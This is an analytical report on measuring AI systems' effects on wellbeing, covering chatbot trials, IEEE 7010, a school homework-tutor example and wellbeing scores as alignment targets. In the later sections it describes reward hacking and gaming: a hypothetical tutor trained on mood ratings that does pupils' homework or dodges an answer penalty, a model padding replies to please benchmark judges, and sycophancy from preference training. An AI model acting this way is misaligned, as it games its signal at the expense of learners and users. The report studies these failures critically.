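Surveying more pupils would hardly help, because there are too few schools. If the authority surveyed only 100 pupils in each school, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.27 to 0.32, at half the cost. If it could spread the same 4,000 pupils over 40 schools, the smallest detectable effect would fall to 0.22. These numbers depend on the intraclass correlation, which the authority has to guess until it has its own data. If the correlation were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the interval would run from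 about −0.35 to 0.15.

### What trials of technology have found

The results of similar trials are the best guide to a plausible effect. The most direct predecessors of these trials are the Facebook deactivation experiments by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2026, which studied what happens when people temporarily stop using social media. Zhao and colleagues summarise this work as showing that abstaining can increase offline social activity and improve subjective wellbeing.

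Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design for AI. The design suits a technology that most people already use, because people who have never tried it will become harder to recruit. The 625 participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes such as work. Compared with the one-day group, those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and reported more in-person contact. The *p*-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

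The result is interesting but fragile. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be inflated by chance, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10 SD. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most.

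Other trials vary the kind of AI that people use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who talked to the chatbot by voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent. The coefficients were −0.04 for a neutral voice and −0.03 for an engaging one. Whether the units are points on the four-point scale or standard deviations, these effects are about a twentieth of a standard deviation or less.

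*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked every weekday for four weeks to a model that the researchers had made more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and likely to act like a friend. The researchers combined answers to established mental health scales, including the WHO-5, into scores for emotional and social health. The warmer models made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned to discuss politics.

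This null result is useful because the narrow intervals rule out all but a very small effect on emotional health. Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health after three weeks, but they had only 183 participants. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, so their study could much more easily have missed a real effect.

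Kirk and colleagues' trial also shows why the timing of measurement matters. Participants felt better straight after talking to the warmer models than after talking to the colder ones, and at first rated the warmer models 11 points higher out of 100 for engagement. By the twentieth session, that difference had shrunk to 4 points. A product team that surveyed users only after their first conversation would have recorded a success and missed this decline.

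Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic group seems to have enjoyed that time less. The style of AI made no difference to how good or bad people felt in general.

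Other studies may not find an effect of 0.20 SD, for three reasons. The researchers chose situations in which flattery could do damage, such as a user who wants to end a friendship. They registered this outcome as exploratory, not as one of their main tests. They also divided the difference by the spread of people's averages over several weeks, which is narrower than the spread of single answers, so the same difference would look smaller in a single survey. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) add in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the main estimates compare one AI with another, although the trial had a group without AI. The estimates therefore show that sycophantic AI did worse than neutral AI, but are weaker evidence about whether people would be better off with neither.

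| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981; four weeks | Voice against text | Loneliness lower by 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; four weeks | Warmer against colder AI | Emotional health 0.00 SD; social health +0.04 SD, not significant |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183; three weeks | Companion chatbot against word games | No significant overall effect on loneliness or social health |
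| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; three weeks | Sycophantic against neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions lower by 0.20 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625; two weeks | 14 days against one day without AI | Loneliness lower by 0.10 SD; no significant effect on broader wellbeing |

A system built to improve wellbeing may have a larger effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion app improved in both emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it. But most AI systems, including homework tutors, have other purposes, and for those the trials suggest planning for an effect on general wellbeing of at most 0.1 SD.

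### Planning for a small effect

An effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points on the life satisfaction question. If the tutor had an effect of that size, a trial in the authority's 20 schools would have a 53% chance of detecting it. For the usual 80% chance, the authority would need about 38 schools, or about 150 if the effect were 0.05 SD. A company that can randomise individual users has an easier task, but if it only compares final scores, it still needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

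Even these figures may be optimistic for a school. The trials in the table recruited adults, and most studied conversation with a chatbot, which is more closely related to loneliness than learning fractions is.

The authority would do better to rely on indicators that the tutor affects more directly. If hours in bed have a standard deviation of one hour and the correlations are the same as before, the authority could detect an average change of about 8 minutes a night with the 20 schools. A change of that size would occur if a third of the pupils went to bed 25 minutes later, which is roughly what the focus groups predicted. So the authority has a fair chance of learning whether the tutor makes children sleep less, but it probably won't learn whether the tutor makes them less satisfied with life.

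The trials in the table are also limited by their length. They lasted between two and four weeks, and nobody knows whether their effects would grow or fade over a year. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, but only at the follow-up two weeks after it ended. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that outcomes such as regret and progress towards one's goals appear late, and that companies rarely follow users for long enough to see them. The authority could learn more by making the second 10 schools wait a whole year instead of a term, though parents at those schools might not welcome the delay.

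### People who never use the system

Trials usually survey the people who use the technology, so they can miss its effects on others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, some participants who could no longer ask an AI asked relatives for recipes and coworkers for ideas instead. This may have been good for the participants, but the experiment doesn't show whether the coworkers liked being asked.

Effects on non-users can also bias the comparison between them and users. Suppose the authority had given the tutor to half the pupils in every school. A girl without it might lose touch with a friend who used to phone her about homework but now asks the tutor. If pupils with and without the tutor became lonelier by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference, and the authority would wrongly conclude that the tutor had no effect.

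Giving the tutor to whole schools avoids most of this, because friends at the same school usually get it together. The survey then measures the combined effect of using the tutor and of having classmates who use it. To separate the two, the authority would need a third group of schools in which only half the pupils had the tutor, so that it could compare the pupils without it to pupils in schools that had no tutor. With only 20 schools, the three groups would be too small to estimate either effect well.

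Some effects reach any comparison group an evaluator could choose. If the tutor puts the town's private maths teachers out of work, or if parents everywhere come to expect instant marking, the waiting schools are affected too, and the difference in differences subtracts the shared effect from the result. Anderson and colleagues similarly complain that commercial AI companies optimise each user's satisfaction and leave effects on society, such as polarisation, to audits after the fact. Ruan and colleagues worry that people who talk to each other less gradually get worse at it, even if a loneliness questionnaire shows nothing at first.

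Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects like the ones they found could have serious consequences across hundreds of millions of users. This is possible, but it assumes that an effect measured over three weeks lasts and is about the same for people unlike the participants.

To study effects on a whole community, researchers would have to randomise communities, and few organisations can run a trial across 40 towns. Researchers usually compare local statistics with those of similar towns instead, which has all the weaknesses of a matched comparison. On a smaller scale, the authority could add a question about brothers and sisters to its existing survey of parents. It could also telephone the private maths teachers, of whom there are probably about a dozen, and ask how much work they are getting.

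## Changing the system in response to the results

An assessment improves people's lives only if someone acts on its results. IEEE 7010 covers this step in the second half of its fourth activity (improvement) and in its fifth (iteration).

### What IEEE 7010 leaves to the organisation

Schiff and colleagues say that the results should inform the system's design, development, monitoring and management. But IEEE 7010 does not specify all the actions an organisation should take, because the right response depends on the product, its effects and the organisation's circumstances. This is a fair reason, since a tutoring system that keeps children up late needs a very different remedy from a delivery robot that blocks the pavement.

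An organisation can complete all five activities and still leave its product unchanged. Most of the actions that Schiff and colleagues describe under iteration would improve the assessment itself, through better conversations with stakeholders, a better dashboard and better data plans. They also hope that organisations will get more efficient at changing their software and business processes, but they don't say how much harm should prompt a change.

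### A university that kept asking

Good indicators can also fail to show an organisation what to do. Design researchers at Delft University of Technology faced this problem in early 2020, when the administration asked them how to support students and staff during the COVID-19 lockdown. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes the two-year project that followed. It notes that an administrator who learns that the average score on the Satisfaction With Life Scale is 21 still doesn't know what to change.

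Their survey, My Wellness Check, therefore combined general questions about life satisfaction and mood with specific ones about things like sleep, loneliness, money and working conditions at home. It also had boxes for written answers. The researchers interviewed about 15 students and 7 staff to find topics, then watched over video as about 40 students completed a draft. They ran the survey five times with students and three times with staff. People started 20,311 questionnaires and finished 16,833.

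After each round, 20 to 40 people, including student representatives, counsellors, deans and the vice-rector, met in an online workshop. Each had several hundred written answers to read beforehand. One student had proposed silent discos with a circle on the floor for each dancer, and another wanted the university to organise groups where international students could meet. The group discussed which ideas were urgent and feasible, and the researchers took the resulting list to the university's leaders. A manager can ignore an average more easily than 300 complaints, so having senior managers read the answers themselves was probably the best part of the design.

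| Students' answers | June 2020 | Autumn 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Often feel lonely | 31% | 40% | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| Feel they belong at the university | 57% | 41% | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Confident of graduating on time | 50% | 45% | 42% | 42% | 35% |

Van der Maden and colleagues report that the results informed action by everyone from top administrators to individual students. Life satisfaction recovered after March 2021, but so did much else as students returned to campus, and there was no comparison group. Only 1,492 of about 27,000 students completed the last survey. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't prove that the whole system worked. In an experiment with 1,719 students, they found that the questionnaire had more predictive value than other wellbeing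 assessments and was better to fill in.

The survey changed in every round, and the student version ranged from 55 to 91 items. The changes kept the survey relevant, but students rated their academic experience only in the last two rounds, so nobody can tell how that experience changed over the first year. An organisation that revises its dashboard should keep a few questions the same in every round.

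### The Positive AI method

The university project led to the first version of a design method. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, say that IEEE 7010 helps organisations define and measure wellbeing and keep checking it, but doesn't guide designers from the findings to concrete changes. Their Positive AI method borrows from IEEE 7010 and tries to fill this gap. It has five phases:

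1. **Contextualise.** Designers read the research on wellbeing, map the parts of the system and talk to users. They end up with hypotheses about which part of the system affects which part of wellbeing. For the invented school authority's tutor, one might be that an endless supply of exercises delays bedtime.
2. **Operationalise.** They make the hypotheses measurable, using general scales for wellbeing and specific indicators for its likely causes, such as the time of a pupil's last exercise.
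3. **Design.** They devise changes to the algorithm, the interface or the wider experience, which can include rules for using the system. A message telling users that they are "all caught up" is an interface change.
4. **Implement.** Engineers build the changes and users test them. The designers stay involved, so that they notice when the product departs from the plan.
5. **Reiterate.** The team checks whether the changes worked and whether the hypotheses still hold, then starts again.

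The first two phases are largely similar to the early activities of IEEE 7010. They add a useful link between parts of the system and parts of wellbeing, which gives the team something to change when an indicator gets worse. Without that link, the school authority could learn that pupils are sleeping less but not know whether the exercises, the hints or the weekly reports are the cause.

Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend introducing changes slowly, in small steps, so that designers can connect each shift in wellbeing to a particular component. This makes effects easier to attribute but harder to detect. If a whole homework tutor barely moves a general wellbeing score, a new message on one of its screens won't move it noticeably. Small steps therefore work only with indicators that measure what each change directly affects.

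### Three students and 17 experts

The group tried out versions of the method in five master's courses, then studied three novice designers in detail. Each redesigned a familiar kind of product:

- *MiHue* is a dating app that highlights both the interests two people share and the ones that make each of them unusual.
- *FoodVibe* is a food app that suggests recipes based on past meals and on the people the user eats with, whom it identifies by facial recognition. After user tests, the student suggested using avatars to protect privacy.
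- *Explore More* is a feature for Spotify that guides listeners through unfamiliar genres on an interactive map.

All three students found the research on wellbeing overwhelming and couldn't tell when they had read enough. They struggled to turn aims such as personal growth into metrics or technical requirements. They had no finished examples to compare their work with, and one said that "you don't really know when you are doing it right". They became more confident as they tested their ideas with users, and in the end were satisfied with their designs.

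The Spotify project shows how easily the second phase can go wrong. The student measured wellbeing as engagement with unfamiliar genres, hypothesizing that variety would lead to personal growth. By that measure, a listener who left an unfamiliar genre playing in the background without paying attention to it would count as a success. For much the same reason, the school authority rejected minutes of tutor use as an indicator.

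Van der Maden and colleagues then asked 17 design experts, 10 of whom were also experts in AI and 7 in wellbeing, to judge the three concepts. For each concept, the experts read an illustrated story of 700 to 900 words about someone using the product. They then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): the story was believable, the product could realistically promote wellbeing, a company would find it attractive to develop, and a company could feasibly develop it. Van der Maden and colleagues described the average ratings as "moderately high". Explore More scored highest for attractiveness to companies.

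The experts rated concepts, so the study doesn't show that any of the products improved a user's wellbeing. The stories about the concepts were also rather positive, as two experts noted. In the one about MiHue, a lonely newcomer to Amsterdam soon matches with a man who shares her love of books and stargazing. Van der Maden and colleagues treat the variation in ratings as a sign of valid data, but it is weak evidence, since experts who were guessing would also give varying ratings.

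The studies also do not show that the method was responsible for the quality of the designs. The students had regular coaching from the people who invented it, and nobody compared them with students who were told only to design for wellbeing. Van der Maden and colleagues propose that comparison, along with long-term studies of professional teams, but neither seems to have been published yet. For now, the method is a sensible way to generate changes, but an organisation that uses it still has to test whether those changes work.

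### When indicators move in opposite directions

Between March and November 2021, the Delft students' life satisfaction rose from 5.3 to 6.1, while the share who felt they belonged at the university fell from 41% to 33%. A university that looked at only one of these figures would have either seen no cause for concern or treated the situation as a crisis, depending on which one it chose.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue in their paper on the challenges of Positive AI that such conflicts have no optimal solution. A social media platform that encourages contact may help users' relationships but reduce their freedom to do something else. What is good for one person may not be good for their family, and someone who wants company every night after moving to a new city may want it less a year later. They recommend keeping several strategies available, proceeding in small steps and consulting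 stakeholders repeatedly.

This advice is good for a platform that can adjust its product indefinitely, but a school authority must eventually decide whether to renew a contract. Adding all the indicators into one score is a poor way to make that decision. If the tutor raises maths results by 2 marks but reduces pupils' sleep by 9 minutes, a single score requires staff to decide how many minutes of sleep a mark is worth. Nobody will agree on that number, and readers of the total won't see which one the staff chose.

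It seems better to set a limit on the most serious harm, regardless of gains elsewhere, and to weigh the other results openly. Staff should also check whether the pupils who gain are also the ones who lose. If the pupils who improve in maths finish by 7 p.m. and the ones who lose sleep are still working at 11, closing the tutor earlier could remove most of the conflict.

### Slow wellbeing and fast software

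Life satisfaction rarely changes much in a week, but a supplier may update its software weekly. A tutoring system updated that often would go through about a dozen versions between the September and December surveys.

Van der Maden and colleagues describe two problems that this mismatch causes. Companies optimise what they can observe quickly, so a streaming service learns that viewers want one more episode but not that they regret it at work the next morning. Managers also expect results within a quarter and may disband a wellbeing team before its work has had time to produce them. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest an intermediate layer of measurement, such as asking viewers how their habits affect their sleep and longer-term goals.

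The authority could check the usage log every week for exercises done after 10 p.m., ask a few classes the question about bedtimes every month, and keep running the full survey every term. The weekly and monthly checks are good for spotting faults, which staff can ask the supplier to fix without waiting for December. But these checks shouldn't be used as proof of success, because pupils who stop doing exercises at 10 might just switch to videos.

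### A decision rule for the homework tutor

By December the authority will have paid for licences and trained its teachers, and some of its managers will have praised the tutor in public. Almost any result will then look like a reason to carry on. To guard against this, the authority can publish a rule in September stating which decision each result will lead to.

Such decision rules would go beyond current practice. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) urges designers of tools based on large language models to state at the outset which specific benefits a tool will reliably deliver, and for whom. It calls such measurable goals "curiously uncommon" in commercial tools. A decision rule would also specify what happens if the tool doesn't deliver those benefits.

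The authority bases its rule on time in bed and maths scores, and decides that the smallest loss of sleep that matters is an average of 10 minutes a night. An effect is "clear" if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| 95% interval for lost time in bed | Clear gain in maths | No clear gain in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below 10 minutes | **Continue**, and give the tutor to the other 10 schools | **Longer trial** |
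| Includes both zero and 10 minutes | **Longer trial** | **Longer trial** |
| Excludes zero and reaches 10 minutes or more | **Redesign**, while the other 10 schools wait | **Withdraw** |

Under the earlier assumptions about the survey, the margin is about 6 minutes either way. An estimated loss of less than 4 minutes therefore falls in the top row, and a loss of more than 6 minutes falls in the bottom row.

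If maths scores clearly fall, the authority withdraws the tutor regardless of its effect on sleep. If WHO-5 scores clearly fall or teachers' marking hours clearly rise, the authority redesigns the tutor where it would otherwise have continued with it. In the first term, it cannot base any decision on life satisfaction or the parents' question about arguments. The authority may extend the trial only once, until Easter, because repeated extensions could amount to continuing with the tutor. After that, it treats an unclear effect on sleep as a loss, and withdraws the tutor if there is still no clear gain in maths.

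Any head teacher who learns of serious harm to even one child can switch the tutor off that day, without waiting for average results. It stays off until the authority's head of safeguarding is satisfied with the repair.

Suppose the December estimate is a loss of 9 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 15, and maths scores have clearly risen. The rule requires a redesign. The usage log shows many exercises after 10 p.m., which fits the hypothesis about the endless supply of exercises. The supplier could limit the number of exercises per evening, add a message that the pupil has done enough, or close the tutor at 9 p.m. Teachers could stop praising the pupils who do the most.

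The authority then has to test the repair. If the second 10 schools wait until Easter, they can serve as the comparison group again, with the December survey as the new baseline. The trial can reliably detect a change of about 8 minutes, so it would probably show a full recovery of the lost 9 minutes but miss a recovery of 4 or 5.

The staff who bought the tutor shouldn't make the final decision. An analyst who had no part in the purchase could apply the rule, and the authority's board could vote on the outcome at a public meeting before Christmas. The supplier may correct factual errors but has no vote. Unforeseen circumstances may justify departing from the rule, but the board must then publish its reasons next to the rule's original text.

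If the authority signs a three-year contract that gives it no right to leave and doesn't require the supplier to make changes, it can act only on the first row. It needs to negotiate a right to leave and a duty to make changes before September, while the supplier still wants the sale.

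## Using wellbeing scores as a target for AI alignment

Under the school authority's rule, people read the survey results and decide what to do about the tutor. A more ambitious idea is to design the software itself to improve wellbeing. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. An alignment target is the quantity or standard of behaviour that developers train, select or correct a system to satisfy.

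van der Maden and colleagues compare the problem to a car repair, in which the owner expects the mechanic to do the job efficiently and at a fair price. The homework tutor is a harder case. The authority pays for it, the supplier builds it and the pupils use it, and what a 12-year-old wants at 9 p.m. may simply be for the homework to be over.

Stray (2020) made an early case for this approach in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, arguing that large commercial systems may be able to manage their harmful side effects on communities by monitoring established wellbeing metrics. In his post for Partnership on AI, he noted that virtually every AI algorithm maximises some metric, so a social media product that maximises engagement may end up addicting people to clickbait. He also described two companies that appear to have changed their metrics. YouTube began measuring user satisfaction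 around 2015, and Facebook added wellbeing metrics in 2017.

These cases suggest that a large platform can make such a change. But changing a metric does not necessarily improve anyone's life, since a viewer can be satisfied with a fourth hour of videos without being better off. Stray also considered the objectives of both the algorithms and the teams who build them. A wellbeing score has to meet much stricter demands as an algorithm's objective than as a team's.

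### Three uses of a score

A developer can use a wellbeing score to *check* a system that people already use, as the authority does in December. It can *select* between versions by giving them to different people and keeping the one with the better scores. Or it can use the score as a *training signal*, so that software automatically makes the behaviour that precedes high scores more common.

| Demand | Checking | Selecting | Training |
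|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a term may do | Once per comparison | After most sessions or replies |
| Attribution | To the whole system | To one version | To particular replies |
| Weighting | Readers can weigh the results case by case | A rule for ranking versions | A number or rule for every trade-off |
| Resistance to gaming | Needed mainly against people | Needed more as versions multiply | Needed against constant pressure from the software |
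| IEEE 7010 dashboard | Suitable | Usable, with random assignment and a few sensitive indicators | Unsuitable by itself |

Attribution is the most obvious obstacle to training on wellbeing scores. Suppose each of the 2,000 pupils gets 20 replies from the tutor on each of 60 evenings. By December the tutor has produced 2.4 million replies, and the authority has 2,000 answers to its question about life satisfaction. If a girl's answer has dropped from 8 to 7, any or none of the 1,200 replies she received could have contributed. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

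Selecting between versions avoids most of this problem, because the developer only has to attribute a change in wellbeing to a version of the system. But the effects are likely to be small. If two versions differ by 0.05 standard deviations (SD) in their effect on general wellbeing, a developer needs about 6,300 people on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company with millions of users but not for the school authority.

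The dashboard also doesn't assign weights to its indicators. That works for checking a system's effects on wellbeing, but training a system requires fixed weights for maths marks and sleep, to score replies that are good for one and bad for the other.

None of this counts against IEEE 7010 as published, since its scope is assessment. IEEE's literature on ethical design has sometimes been more ambitious. Van der Maden and colleagues quote a passage from it that would make increasing wellbeing "our metric for progress in the algorithmic age". But people can use a metric to judge progress without making it a reward for software, and the dashboard is good enough only for judging progress.

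### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains why this applies to AI. Designers have to write an objective function that reduces complicated inputs to one number, as a proxy for a goal they can't write down directly. The paper describes the same problem in competitive societies, where competition plays the role of optimisation. A supplier competing for school contracts on its wellbeing score would therefore be under similar pressure to its software to raise the score, even if wellbeing didn't improve.

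The mildest form of the problem is bad luck with random error. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a chatbot on 100 people each. The versions' true effects on wellbeing have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, while the random error in each group's average is 0.10 SD. The share of the variation in scores that is real is then:

0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.20

On average, the version with the highest score will look about 0.17 SD better than a typical version, but only a fifth of that advantage, 0.03 SD, will be real. The rest is luck, because picking the highest score also selects for lucky scores. If the company tested each version on 10,000 people instead, about 96% of the winner's advantage would be real.

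More data does not help when the proxy and the goal systematically part company. Suppose the supplier asks pupils to rate their mood from 0 to 10 after each session, and trains the tutor to get high ratings. The software tries out different replies and makes the ones followed by good moods more likely. The (invented) results for four ways of dealing with a stuck pupil are:

| What the tutor does | Average mood after the session | Extra maths marks by December |
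|---|---|---|
| Gives a curt hint | 5.5 | 1 |
| Gives a friendly hint | 6.5 | 3 |
| Gives a friendly hint, then the last step | 7.5 | 2 |
| Does the exercise | 8.5 | 0 |

If the supplier's pilot included only the two kinds of hint, mood would look like an excellent proxy for learning, since both were higher with the friendly hint. However, training continues past the friendly hint because mood can still improve, and it ends with a tutor that does the homework and pupils who are in a very good mood at ten past seven. This can happen without the software understanding or intending it, because training keeps moving it towards higher ratings, and the tutor gets the highest ratings by doing the homework, when a better mood no longer goes with more learning.

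The supplier could subtract points whenever the tutor reveals an answer. The tutor might then learn to show a worked example that differs from the homework by one digit, or to set exercises so easy that nobody gets stuck. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) argues that however many obvious terms designers add to a reward function, a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find a solution they didn't anticipate. In its example, the reward function seems entirely reasonable, but all the cars stop some time after deployment.

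One example can't establish such a general claim. Each correction does rule something out, and a weak optimiser may never find the remaining gaps. But the supplier can't tell beforehand what those gaps are, so replacing one mood question with indicators from all twelve domains would improve the target without making it safe.

Chatbots have already had a problem similar to the tutor's. Developers commonly train them on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Anderson and colleagues argue that models trained this way fail to distinguish emotional support from endorsement of whatever the user believes. They note that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

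### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

If changes in people's wellbeing take too long to measure, a developer might grade the AI's answers instead. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for this purpose. Gloo, a technology company, directed the work. The benchmark covers seven dimensions of a good life: health, finances, relationships, happiness, character, a sense of meaning, and faith.

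The first six come from Tyler VanderWeele's Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. Hilliard and colleagues added faith after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more broadly. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 69% have a correct answer according to the paper's breakdown, although its text gives the figure as more than 75%. Many of these come from existing tests of AI systems in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. The other questions need open-ended answers, for instance to someone who has damaged a neighbour's property or wonders whether they are isolating themselves too much.

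Other language models grade the open-ended answers, each acting as an expert in one dimension. A judge first decides whether the answer is relevant to its dimension, then answers 25 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is actionable. The weighted total ranges from −103 to 32.5. The benchmark sets negative totals to 0 and rescales the rest to between 0 and 100. An answer that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, so it scores 0 whatever its other merits. A refusal to answer also scores 0.

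Judges also grade answers to questions from other dimensions. If an answer about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, for example, the relationships judge assesses that part. A model has three scores in each dimension: one for correct answers, one for free-form answers on the topic and one for relevant answers on other topics. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three scores, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

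The first results covered 28 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67, and the smallest Llama 3.2 model scored lowest with 44. Hilliard and colleagues count 90 as strong alignment, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". The models averaged 81 for finances but 35 for faith. All of these models are more than a year old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

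Leaving out faith would raise the highest score, o3's, from 72 to 78. The model answered 74% of the factual questions on religion correctly, but judges gave it 43 for its free-response answers on faith and 25 for how it handled faith when other topics came up. Churchgoers and atheists may disagree about whether an adviser on other topics should do more to address faith.

The character scores have a different problem. The factual questions in that dimension require a model to identify which of two short scenarios is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. There are four possible answers, so guessing should get about 25%. Eleven of the 28 models scored below that, and GPT-4o mini got 6%. Some quirk in how the models responded to the format seems a more plausible explanation than moral judgement worse than random guessing. These questions make up more than a fifth of the benchmark.

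### What the geometric mean can and can't do

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one dimension couldn't hide weakness in another. To get it, one multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root. Consider a model that scores 80 in six dimensions and 20 in relationships:

- Arithmetic mean: (6 × 80 + 20) ÷ 7 ≈ 71.4
- Geometric mean: (80⁶ × 20)^(1/7) ≈ 65.6

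The geometric mean also gives the developer more reason to work on the weak dimension. Raising relationships from 20 to 30 adds 3.9 points to the overall score, while raising another dimension from 80 to 90 adds only 1.1. With an arithmetic mean, either change would add 1.4.

Under the geometric mean, a model that scores very low on relationships can still beat one that scores 60 in every dimension. The total falls to zero only if a dimension scores zero. A developer that wants to prevent very low scores in any dimension should set a minimum for each one. The geometric mean also requires a decision about weights, since treating all seven dimensions as equally important is itself such a decision.

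### Good answers and better lives

A high score on the benchmark shows that a model's answers satisfied the judges, but not that the answers improve anyone's life. The judges may be wrong about what good advice is, and people may not benefit from good advice. For example, a model could get full marks for health by telling every pupil to go to bed at ten, even if the pupils stay up to keep talking to it.

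A 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Anderson and colleagues, supports the distinction. People readily followed personal advice from an AI, but their wellbeing did not improve. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require a study that follows them over time. They also note that the benchmark tests single questions rather than extended conversations, and that they have not yet compared the judges with human experts. At least one judge came from OpenAI, whose model scored highest, though research is mixed on whether models favour others in their own family.

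The benchmark is quick and attributes each score to a particular answer, as a training signal should, but a model trained on it could learn to game it. For example, the model could end every reply, even one about retirement savings, with sentences about family and purpose and perhaps a short blessing. The judges might well give these replies higher marks, while users would learn to ignore the added sentences. The benchmark is more useful for catching obviously bad answers before release, provided that the developer also surveys people afterwards.

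### The 2026 proposals

Three papers from 2026 propose more direct ways to aim AI at wellbeing. None reports a trial of a system built the way it recommends, so they offer little direct evidence that their methods work. They differ mainly in how directly they would tie training to a wellbeing score.

In an approach they call positive alignment, Laukkonen and colleagues would make flourishing a goal at every stage of development, from the choice of training data to a finished assistant's memory. They think alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can follow every rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent. Their case against relying on users' preferences is persuasive, because people often prefer a quick answer to understanding. But they don't want a single score either, and warn that training a system towards one proxy for wellbeing, such as happiness,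 may distort the wellbeing it is meant to serve.

Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow people over time, supplemented by short-term markers that might predict lasting benefits. One such marker is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone next time. This is a much better target for a homework tutor than mood, and the authority could test it by giving pupils a similar exercise a week later without the tutor. The test result is still a proxy, and a tutor could learn to teach exactly that exercise. Laukkonen and colleagues say they offer no full solution and concede that people can agree more easily on what counts as harm than on what counts as flourishing.

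Anderson and colleagues make the narrower proposal that companies offer at least one widely available, optional mode that is optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users' immediate preferences would remain the objective for tasks like coding and summarising. In the new mode, the user could ask the AI to act as a concierge who does tasks for them, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The AI would give brief reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

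They describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

1. Markers in a single reply that psychology links to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too early.
2. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out, which gives the training software something to work with before the outcome is known.
3. Direct comparison of whole conversations, preferring those after which people report less regret or greater clarity.

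Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a good sign. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and perhaps true. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but ratings of individual replies would not detect this. Only the third kind of signal would directly measure the user's regret, and it requires people to answer questions weeks later. The first two are easier to collect because they are proxies, and researchers would have to show that they predict outcomes in people's lives. Anderson and colleagues sensibly propose using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

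Ruan and colleagues come closest to writing wellbeing into the objective. They measure flourishing in six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), combine them as a weighted sum *F*, and propose that AI systems maximise:

*R* = α*Π* + β*F*

Here *Π* is the traditional goal, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. Small changes in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose version A of a product scores 10 for profit and 60 for flourishing, while version B scores 14 and 55. With both weights at 0.5, A wins by 35 to 34.5. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, B wins by 30.4 to 30. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 in a future economy of abundance, but the influence of *F* also depends on α and the units. If a company counted its profit in single euros, *F* would hardly affect the total.

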